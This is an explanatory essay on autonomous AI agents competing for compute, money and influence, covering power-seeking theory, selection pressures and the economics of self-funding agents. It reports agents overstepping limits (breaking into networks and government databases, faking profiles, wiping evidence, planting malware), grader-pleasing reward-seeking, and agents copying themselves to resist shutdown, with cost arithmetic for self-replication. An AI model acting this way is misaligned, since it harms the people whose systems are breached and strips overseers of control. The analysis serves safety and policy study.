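# Competition between autonomous AI systems for resources and influence, and how it could diverge from the interests of states

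## What it means for AI systems to compete, and what states want

Autonomous AI systems compete when two or more of them pursue goals that draw on the same limited resource, such as computing power, money, customers, access to a network or a legislator's attention. The subject was mostly theoretical when AI models only answered questions and people took any action. By late 2026, companies sold software that searches the web, buys goods and keeps working while its user sleeps, and a few experimenters had launched programs that pay their own bills. States have a stake in this competition because they depend on the same resources. They collect taxes in money and apply their laws to computers located in their territory. States may also deploy their own AI systems to compete.

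### An agent, its principal and the machines underneath

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. In a 2025 essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva add that an agent makes its own plan and can interact with online services, physical equipment and other agents for long periods without human intervention.

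One example is the dot, a personal assistant that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, includes in its subscriptions. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot has its own computer, can use the apps its user connects, and keeps working towards a goal between conversations. The user decides what it may do alone and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes a dot that notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

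The user in that story is the dot's principal, meaning the person, company or state that an agent acts for. An agent can have more than one principal. An employee's dot works for the employee, but on company plans an administrator can opt the whole workplace out of dots.

OpenAI holds the weights and compute that dot needs to exist. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and compute is the chips, electricity and machine time needed to train or run it. Whoever has both can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and can't take back control of them later. An agent ends if its compute is cut off. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, compares compute to food, except that an agent with more compute can also run more copies, reason through more steps and keep more in memory.

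*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for an AI agent to count as self-sovereign. The agent works without real-time oversight. It pays for its own compute and obtains enough resources to keep running without a fixed sponsor. It can move or copy itself between computers, so no single party, including its owner, can easily shut it down. It can also change its own methods when circumstances change.

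They also describe four levels on the way there. A dot is at Level 1, because others supply its accounts, compute and means of payment, and revoking its credentials stops it. To reach Level 2, it would need to control its own money and earn enough to cover its running costs, though its host could still shut it down. A Level 3 agent starts new copies on rented machines faster than anyone shuts down the old ones. A Level 4 agent also revises its strategy and code as platforms try to stop it, and whether it continues no longer depends much on what its developer wants.

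Some existing agents have part of this. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a system running since 2024 in which agents hold their own crypto wallets and social-media accounts, issue tokens to pay for their upkeep and breed successor agents. The agents run in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that hide their contents even from the person who deployed the agent. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) concludes that no human can intervene to stop them. That may be too strong, since the processors are still housed in somebody's building. Having a wallet also doesn't make an agent ownerless. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, the principal usually keeps the owner keys, sets the objective and takes the surplus.

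A self-sovereign agent can still be obedient. A rogue agent acts against its principal's instructions or outside its authority, and it can do so while depending entirely on its owner's machines. In Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball discusses the OpenAI agents that got into the network of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. He calls them rogue but not sovereign, because their weights never left OpenAI's computers and they did not try to obtain other computers. An agent that lawfully sold translations to cover its server bill would be self-sovereign but not rogue. A misaligned agent has aims that differ from those its developers or principal intended, whether or not it has yet done anything wrong.

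### Three kinds of competition

The term "AI race" usually refers to states and companies competing through AI. Two governments might compete for chips, or two developers for customers. People make the decisions, and the competitors are the same kinds of organisation that once competed over steel and oil.

When agents compete on behalf of principals, they can take over many of the tactical decisions. For example, OpenAI proposes that a dot could watch property websites for apartments that match its user's budget. Two dots whose users have similar tastes will eventually pursue the same apartment. The users will win or lose it, but their dots may decide how fast to reply, how much of the budget to reveal, and what to tell the landlord.

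The SIPRI paper describes the same structure with more at stake than an apartment. One state deploys an agent to penetrate foreign networks, and another deploys an agent to defend its own. The attacking agent might learn that more aggressive attacks open up more targets, and the defending agent that active defence, which can include striking back, protects better than passive defence. As each agent gets better at its job, the two states slide into escalating cyberattacks that neither government chose. This thought experiment assumes that nobody has put proper human oversight or rules for managing escalation in place, but it doesn't require either agent to malfunction.

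An agent competes for itself when it uses what it wins to keep itself running. Ball, in Hyperdimensional, expects self-sovereign agents to take piecework on platforms such as Upwork and to underbid one another until the pay barely covers their compute. Competing for itself does not imply that an agent has feelings. The argument in *How to Count AIs* requires only that an agent needs compute to pursue any goal, not that it cares about its existence in any deep sense.

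In practice, whether an agent works for a principal or for itself depends on who controls its money. Qu and colleagues describe three ways in which an agent that copies itself could share income with its developer. The copies may share one wallet, from which the developer can withdraw funds. Each copy may instead have a private wallet and hand over part of any surplus above a threshold. Or each may keep everything. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers gain from them. If so, the typical early agent will earn money for a developer but also have enough of its own to keep running if the developer disappears. A court can fine the developer while there is one, but after that it would have to find the agent's wallet and rented machines, which may be abroad.

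### What states are usually taken to want

Ministries, rulers and voters want different things from a state, but scholars still find it useful to treat each state as having a few aims. The main one is survival. Kenneth Waltz based *Theory of International Politics* (1979) on the assumption that states seek at least to survive, in a world where no higher authority will protect them. Control of force and territory is a close second. In the lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory, so being unable to enforce its orders in part of that territory threatens its status as a state. States also seek revenue to pay for these aims. Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) traces how European rulers built up their tax administrations largely to fight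 wars.

Scholars agree less about how much states care about their standing relative to rivals. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), holds that great powers seek as large a share of world power as they can get, while Waltz thought they cared first about keeping the position they had. Suppose a treaty that let agents trade freely across a border would raise one country's output by 5 per cent and its rival's by 10. The first country's government would sign if it cared only about its own prosperity, but may refuse if it cares about the gap, even though both countries would be poorer without the treaty.

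Agents can make these aims harder to achieve. Police can go to a data centre's address, but *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* describes networks that sell computing to anyone, including programs, without requiring an account or any jurisdiction's consent. Income tax depends on knowing who earned what, but Qu and colleagues note that controlling a crypto wallet requires only a key, not a verified human identity. The aims can also conflict with each other. A host state, meaning one whose government permits or tolerates an agent running on its territory, might collect fees from agents and in doing so admit something it cannot command.

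### Three ways an outcome can diverge

An outcome diverges from someone's interests when it leaves them worse off than another achievable outcome would have. The alternative must be achievable, because otherwise every disappointment would count as divergence.

Divergence from one state's interests is the ordinary kind. If agents working for one country's firms take over another country's freight brokerage, the second country loses jobs and tax revenue and the first gains them. States lost jobs and taxes to one another long before computers, and agents might change only the speed and scale.

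An outcome diverges from the interests that all states share when every one of them would prefer some other attainable outcome. The spiral of cyberattacks qualifies if both sides end up worse off and no third state gains from their exhaustion. A population of criminal agents that drained bank accounts everywhere would also qualify, unless some government sheltered them in return for a share of the money. The SIPRI paper stresses that agents can cause harm together even when each does as its user intends. It cites the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another contributed to a 15-minute collapse in the US stock market that the paper puts at about $1 trillion. Interests that all states share may be rarer than diplomatic language suggests, though, since a government that cares more about its standing than its wealth could accept a disaster that hurt its rival more.

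States also sometimes serve their citizens badly, and then the state's own aims are the wrong standard for judging what agents do. A government might use agents to watch dissidents and extract revenue more cheaply than officials could, which would further its aims while harming its citizens. An agent that carried banned news past a censor would thwart the state but serve the readers. The interests of a state and its citizens can conflict in a democracy as well. Ball proposes in Hyperdimensional that every agent carry a traceable identifier so that somebody is accountable for what it does, but adds that any such system must still let people speak anonymously.

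### Where things stood in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how much a model can do alone by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People often misread the horizon as how long the model runs. A ten-hour horizon would mean that the model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, and failing the other half is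 a serious problem when money depends on the result.

Models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. This unevenness probably matters for competition. It is easy to check whether a break-in worked or a trade made money, but harder to judge whether someone is steering a business well through a bad year, so some of the skills that a contest over resources rewards may be close to those that are improving fastest.

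Mainstream agents can spend money only under restrictions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, describes a payment service that OpenAI opened in November to some US subscribers. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items and the total, then approves with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a substitute card number, so the agent never sees the real one. OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or periods. Some businesses also restrict agents. Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets. An agent with its own crypto wallet faces fewer of these restrictions. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* names Venice.ai, a service that sells the use of open-weight models for cryptocurrency and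 doesn't require an account.

In October, Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, sorted cases of agents overstepping into four types. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody's system by technical means or trickery, much as human hackers do. Breaking out means getting loose from the environment in which developers meant to contain the agent. Both had happened, and the agents that reached Hugging Face did both. The other two types, full escape and insider infiltration, remained hypothetical, though Sourbut thought they were perhaps not far off. A fully escaped agent would run beyond its developer's reach, on a copy of its weights and on someone else's compute. In insider infiltration, an agent would work against an organisation from a trusted place within it.

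In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also disclosed that agents in its own tests had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organizations". Fortune (2026) reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* adds that agents in the tests tried to trick people into putting malware into an open-source project. In September OpenAI reported that some of its agents had entered outside databases, including Australian and US government ones, after failing to complete the tasks the company had set them.

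Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, objects to calling the agents in these database cases rogue. Higgins argues that nothing appears to have restricted the agents from going into outside servers, and that the word excuses OpenAI. The objection is a good one about blame, since a company is responsible for what it leaves its agents free to do. It has less bearing on whether a state got what it wanted, because the governments concerned had not let anyone's agents into their databases, whatever OpenAI's own rules were.

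Sourbut's hypothetical types also don't cover every way a self-sovereign agent could come about, since an owner could release one deliberately. Ball reports in Hyperdimensional having met people, some of them well-resourced, who intend to release swarms of such agents, either as performance art or because they believe mere computation can never be unsafe. These people can already get the weights they need from open-weight models, but the agents would have to keep paying for compute.

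## Why AI agents would come to seek resources

An agent built to pay its own bills seeks money because that is its job. Most agents have other jobs, such as booking travel or fixing code, and why they would seek money, compute or influence beyond what their principals give them is less obvious. Researchers have offered two explanations. One is that resources help with almost any goal an agent might have. The other is based on how people and markets select which agents to copy and keep running, and it applies even if no agent wants anything.

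### Reasoning from goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro considered a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. More computing power would let it examine more moves, so it has a reason to acquire computing power and the money to buy it. These aims follow from the goal of winning, without anyone programming them in, once the robot can plan well enough to work out how the rest of the world affects its chess. Omohundro expected them to appear in any sufficiently capable goal-seeking system unless its designers counteracted them.

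Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His list of such means also includes keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and improving one's technology. The thesis matters because Bostrom also held that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, people could predict that a very capable agent will want compute even though nobody can predict its final goal.

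In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2015), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares give a mathematical model of why an agent would seek resources. The model divides the world into regions. In each region, the agent can take actions that use up resources and sometimes yield others, which it can then use elsewhere. Suppose the agent cares about what happens in one region, a factory, and is indifferent to another, a forest. If it can get more resources out of the forest than it uses to extract them, and the surplus would improve the factory, then its best plan includes stripping the forest. It leaves the forest alone only if there is nothing useful there or if it cares about the forest for its own sake. However, the model has only one agent, so it leaves out the possibility that others in the forest would fight back, sue or offer to trade for the resources, any of which could make taking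 them a bad plan.

### Measuring power on a small decision tree

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove a more general result. They used Markov decision processes, a standard way of modelling choices over time. An agent starts in one of a finite number of states, picks an action, moves to another state, and collects the reward for each state it visits. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies their value by a factor γ between 0 and 1. A patient agent has a γ close to 1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the largest possible discounted total.

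Their measure, which they write in capitals as POWER, captures how well an agent could pursue many different goals from where it now stands. Each possible goal is a reward function R, which assigns a reward to every state. For each R, one works out the best total the agent could collect from state s, and then one takes the average:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest total reward achievable under R, starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent is already there and can't control that reward. The fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step, since totals grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The result depends on which reward functions are averaged and how much weight each one gets.

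In a simple example, an agent can either shut down for good or keep running. If it keeps running, it reaches a junction where it can settle permanently in state A or state B. The reward for each state, including shutdown, is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Shutdown has a reward because stopping is the best outcome for some goals. After shutdown, the agent receives one fixed reward forever, which averages 1/2, so the POWER of shutdown is 1/2. At the junction, the agent can choose whichever of A and B has the higher reward. The higher of two such rewards averages 2/3, so the POWER of the junction is 2/3. With nine states to settle in instead of two, it would be 9/10.

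This shows that staying on gives the agent more POWER, but whether it is also the best choice depends on the rewards. Any three different rewards, say 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, can be assigned to shutdown, A and B in six ways. In two of them shutdown gets the 0.9, and a patient agent shuts down. In the other four it keeps running. If there were nine places to settle instead of two, shutdown would be best in only one arrangement out of ten. Turner and colleagues proved that a majority of this kind exists, whichever rewards one starts with, in every environment with the right symmetry. Roughly, the options on one side of the fork must include a copy of the options on the other.

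"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" illustrates the result with the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that never changes, while a living player can still reach thousands of other configurations. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most of the ways one could assign rewards to the game's configurations, even though hardly any of them resembles the game's real score.

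The theorem is about keeping options open and doesn't directly cover money or compute. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, and they say they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER would take it from others. Their proof therefore doesn't cover a contest between several agents, the situation where resource-seeking would matter most to a state.

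### From optimal agents to trained ones

No real agent follows an optimal policy in a world with a finite list of states. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed these conditions in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their version covers any decision-maker that can be redirected toward different outcomes by changing a setting, such as its reward function, including anything that chooses by expected utility. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), still predicts power-seeking in trained systems only insofar as they optimise the reward function they were trained on. A trained model might instead have picked up a collection of habits that happened to earn reward, in which case the theorem would be of little use in predicting its behaviour.

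In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) raises a related objection. He argues that Bostrom conflated the claim that resources would raise the chance of achieving many goals with the claim that many agents would therefore pursue resources. Thorstad accepts that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may likewise refuse to pursue one at the expense of the others.

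Thorstad then turns to the counting of arrangements. He strongly prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. Swapping the values he places on those two outcomes would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the options would create many more swaps that favour crime. The number of such swaps does not make him more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random, and training does not assign an AI's values at random either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they suspect that it may be hard to find one that does not reward bad power-seeking.

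Another of Thorstad's objections replaces the single shutdown state in the diagram with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that the agent will tend to go there. If that is right, adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make agents safe. A defender of the theorem could reply that a clever agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, but this would concede that the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. The objection is strong because the number of states depends partly on how the modeller draws them. It does not undermine Omohundro's simpler point, because an agent with a long calculation to run can use more compute however anyone draws the diagram.

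Other philosophers have examined each item on Bostrom's list. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines agents with random desires and asks which choices would still be rational more often than chance. Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to luck, keeping one's present desires, and making choices that leave more options later, but none towards acquiring resources as such. Thorstad, summarising the argument, notes that disempowering humans could even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to deal with. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the bias towards keeping one's goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it has not failed to take the means to any goal it has. This matters for resource-seeking because an agent whose goals might soon change has less reason to save up for a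 distant one.

These critics are mostly arguing against the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity, which requires agents to want power above nearly everything else. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such agents with nation-states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor, in part because they may place some value on the welfare of people abroad. The comparison supports the critics, but finance ministries still have reason for concern, because nation-states that stop well short of obliterating one another still fight over territory and trade. An agent with a similarly moderate desire for power could conceal income or rent servers in a country with little oversight, and neither would require the strong form of instrumental convergence that Thorstad rejects.

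How many resources an agent would seek also depends on its task. An agent that books a flight needs a few minutes of compute, and acquiring a data centre would take far more effort than it could save. An agent told to make as much trading profit as possible can always use more capital. The argument from goals therefore applies best to open-ended tasks, which competing principals have good reasons to set.

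Trained systems have shown something like hoarding, on a small scale. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys in a simple game. When researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Training had led it to pursue keys as an end in themselves, without any reasoning about what keys are good for. Thorstad doubts that language models would make such mistakes, because they understand what people want. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But this is weak evidence about how models would act, because the agents that created fake profiles and wiped the evidence in the AI Security Institute's tests could presumably also have explained what is wrong with fake profiles.

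### Selection without desire

Selection is the process by which some kinds of agent become more common because they are copied, funded or kept running more often. It can fill a market with agents that seek resources even if none of them has worked out that resources are useful. The population geneticist George Price published the standard way of accounting for it in *Selection and Covariance* (1970):

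Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

In this equation, z is the amount of some trait an agent has, and w is the number of copies it leaves in the next generation. A bar means an average over the population, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. Cov(w, z) is the covariance between copies and trait, which is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. Dividing it by the average number of copies gives the effect of selection. The second term is the effect of anything that alters the trait during copying. In that term, Δz is the difference in the trait between an agent's copies and the agent itself, and E is an average that gives more weight to agents that leave more copies.

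Suppose that a company runs four sales agents, each of which spends part of its working time looking for new income instead of finishing its current job. One agent spends 10 per cent of its time this way, two spend 30 per cent and one spends 50 per cent, for an average of 30 per cent. At the end of the month, the company retires all four and starts one copy of each agent for every $100 of profit that agent made. The 10 per cent agent made nothing, so it leaves no copies. The two 30 per cent agents made $200 each and leave two copies each, and the 50 per cent agent made $400 and leaves four.

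That makes eight copies from four agents, an average of 2. Multiplying each agent's copies by its trait and averaging gives (0 + 60 + 60 + 200) / 4 = 80. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 2 × 30 = 60, gives a covariance of 20, and dividing by 2 gives 10. Selection alone therefore raises the average from 30 to 40 per cent in a month. Suppose the company also edits every copy's instructions so that it spends 4 percentage points less time on the search. The second term is then −4, and the average rises to only 36 per cent. The company would need to cut 10 points to keep the average at 30. It selected agents only for profit, but the more profitable agents tended to spend more time looking for money, so it increased that trait without intending to.

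The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any population. It can be used to forecast only if the covariance stays the same, and here it probably wouldn't, because agents that spent all their time looking for work would never finish any. The biologist Steven Frank similarly uses models of natural selection to separate opposing partial causes, and he distinguishes this from calculating what a complex population will do.

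The first term is also zero when all the agents are alike, which is an obstacle to selection among AI agents. Copies of software are identical, and many agents run on the same few models, so any variation must come from different instructions, tools and model versions. If every company used the same model with much the same prompt, copying the profitable agents would change very little.

### Natural selection or breeding

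Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied this reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection occurs when members of a population vary, pass on their traits, and some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all these conditions. Developers release many models, build new ones from old ones, and drop those that lose customers. Companies and armed forces under competitive pressure will favour agents that get results, hand them more decisions, and cut back on supervision that slows them down. Hendrycks expects this to favour agents that deceive people and gain power over time.

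Hendrycks calls such traits selfish in the sense that biologists call genes selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later paper that Hendrycks co-wrote, calls any trait selfish if it expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans. In this sense, an AI behaves selfishly when it helps people build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well, because they lose some control, even if the AI only did what they asked.

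Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that people decide which AI systems to copy. They compare AI development with domestication. People did not breed dogs from the wolves that bit them. Breeders can look ahead and select for docility, and developers can do the same, even in a fiercely competitive market, if customers want docile products. But Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for feral AI systems, which reproduce on their own without human supervision.

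How well the comparison with breeding works depends on what the breeder selects for. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes the selection already under way. During training, developers carry forward the instances of a model whose actions earned a reward and drop the others. Once agents are in use, customers go back to those that finished earlier jobs, and platforms shut out any that break the rules. In these cases the rewards reflect somebody's judgment. But developers also train agents in sandboxes, where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. It therefore rewards any action that completes the task, even if a person watching would have objected.

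Even attentive breeders can get traits they never chose. People bred pugs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. In terms of Price's equation, a breeder controls which animals reproduce but not which other traits vary with the ones she can see. Researchers can test whether customers and voters are in the same position with AI agents.

### Models trained to win customers and votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. Moloch is a god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children, and the blogger Scott Alexander had used the name for competitions that leave everyone worse off. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign messages based on the biographies of real candidates for Congress, and social-media posts about news articles. Each of the three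 tasks used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

For each item, a model wrote two messages for a simulated audience. GPT-4o-mini played 20 different characters, gave each character's thoughts and picked a favourite. In the simpler training method, El and Zou discarded the losing message and trained the model to produce the winning one, along with the reasoning that led to it. This is close to copying agents in proportion to their success, but with messages instead of agents. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the characters would think. El and Zou then used GPT-4o, a larger model, to check the messages for harmful content, and used human raters to confirm that its checks were accurate.

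The following results are for text feedback, the method that produced larger gains on average. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50 per cent of contests between the two.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version | Share of messages flagged, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
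| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; unsafe encouragement: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; unsafe encouragement: 1.0% to 1.4% |

Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing in Quetta from 78 to 80. In the elections task, a model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution before training, and wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution" after training. Populism is a doubtful measure of harm,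 since campaigns have always been free to attack their opponents. Disinformation is a better measure, and it rose by about a quarter for both models in the elections task.

The increases are easy to overstate. The abstract pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama trained with text feedback and the second from Qwen trained with the simpler method. The starting rates were also low. Qwen's disinformation rate on social media nearly tripled, but more than 95 per cent of its posts still passed the check. Llama's disinformation rate there fell by more than a quarter as its posts became more popular, so a model can gain an audience without spreading more disinformation.

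It isn't clear how much the falsehoods helped, either. Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products about 40 per cent more often after training but won hardly any more customers. Some of the increase may therefore be a side effect of the training rather than something the audience rewarded. El and Zou did test one of the gains on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 paired comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more persuasive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the false ones.

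An audience made every selection, which is what matters for the argument between Hendrycks and the defenders of breeding. The simulated customers and voters chose the messages they liked, one at a time, and could not check them against the product description or the candidate's biography. None of the models sought money or votes for itself. They came to mislead people slightly more often because developers trained them on the winning messages.

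### Which traits spread in training

Selection on AI systems is strongest and easiest to measure during training. Most recent agents go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training procedure makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. This process spreads ways of behaving within one model rather than kinds of agent in a population. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, proposes describing models as bundles of computations that influence what the model does and gain or lose influence through selection.

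The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to predict which behaviours reinforcement learning will strengthen. In each round of training, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to how often it already appears multiplied by how much better than average it scores. If two behaviours score equally well but one appears in 20 per cent of attempts and the other in 1 per cent, the common one gains weight 20 times as fast at first. The developers fitted the equation's one constant to a single training run and compared its predictions with the results of 318 runs. How common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning was informative, but adding its advantage under the reward gave better predictions. On this account, a habit of seeking resources would have to appear in some attempts before reinforcement learning could spread it, however well it scored.

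On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and the co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework measures how much each training pressure makes a trait more or less common, so that developers can remove the cause of a bad trait instead of penalising its symptoms. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments over skills that work in only one.

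Some researchers are most concerned about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and supplies it. A skill such as fixing one type of bug earns reward only in tasks with that bug, while guessing what the grader will reward can help in almost any task. In the simple model of training used in the blog post *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end, provided that training is diverse enough. A reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic is also useful across many environments, so a trait's broad usefulness does not prove that it is dangerous.

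Evidence also comes from a production model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at Apollo and OpenAI tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more.

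None of these studies measured whether training makes models accumulate money or compute. But acquiring more of either is, like pleasing the grader, a strategy that helps with many tasks. If developers train agents in varied environments where extra money or compute improves the score, the prediction of van der Weij and colleagues suggests that a general habit of acquiring them could spread. Both explanations would then apply. Resources would be useful for many goals, as Omohundro argued, and training would reward the agents that sought them, whether or not any agent had reasoned that they were useful.

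The strongest point in favour of the breeding comparison is that developers can change the reward when they notice such a habit. This applies less as agents gain control of their own upkeep. Qu and colleagues' Level 3 agent rents machines and starts its own copies, so the number of copies it makes depends on how much money it has. If some such agents send all their income to a developer and others keep a reserve, a month of poor earnings will remove more of the first kind, and the survivors will hold more money on average even if none of them decided to save. This is the feral case that worried Boudry and Friederich, and it can begin only if some agents earn more than their compute costs.

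## Whether an agent can pay for its own computing

An agent that pays for its own computing can keep running if its average hourly income, y, is at least its average hourly running cost, c, most of which is compute. If y is greater than c, the agent can save the difference until it has k, the cost of starting another copy, which takes k / (y − c) hours. An agent at Qu and colleagues' Level 2 has to cover its running costs, and one at Level 3 also has to save enough to start another copy.

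Both conditions concern averages, and an agent can run out of money before its income catches up with its costs. A host that charges by the day may delete an agent whose customers pay at the end of the month, even if the agent would have made a profit over the year. So an agent that pays its own bills also needs enough savings to cover its worst shortfall, which gives it a reason to hoard.

### A worked example

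Qwen3.5-27B is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 27 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 54 gigabytes, so they fit on one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip with about 141 gigabytes of memory. If the chip rents for $3 an hour and the agent has no other costs, the agent needs $72 a day, or $2,160 for a 30-day month. With $500 in savings and no income, it would last just under a week.

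What the agent has to charge depends on how it spends its hours. Suppose that a job takes half an hour, that the agent succeeds half the time, and that customers pay only for success. If it works without a break, it attempts two jobs an hour and gets paid for one, so it needs $3 per completed job. But the rent also runs while the agent looks for customers. If only a quarter of its hours contain paid work, it needs $12. The general formula for the lowest price it can accept is

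price per completed job = c × t / (q × u)

where t is the number of hours per attempt, q is the share of attempts that succeed and u is the share of hours with work to do. Chip rents differ between providers and change with demand, so the table gives the price for three of them.

| Chip rent per hour | Always busy | Busy half the time | Busy a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2 | $4 | $8 |
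| $3 | $3 | $6 | $12 |
| $5 | $5 | $10 | $20 |

None of these prices is high for a job that would take a skilled person an hour. The harder part is probably finding enough such jobs and getting paid for them.

A better model would succeed more often and could attempt better-paid work, but it would also cost more to run. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, storing them takes about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or eight of the same chips, at a cost of $24 an hour. An agent running on Kimi would have to earn eight times as much per hour as one running on the small Qwen model.

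If the Qwen agent earns $4 an hour, its surplus is $1 an hour, or $24 a day. If a new copy needs three days' rent in advance, $216, the agent can afford one every nine days. If every copy earned as much as the original, the population would double every nine days and reach 1,024 after 90 days. Customers would then be paying the agents more than $4,000 an hour in total. The agents are unlikely to find that many customers at the same price.

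### What more agents do to pay

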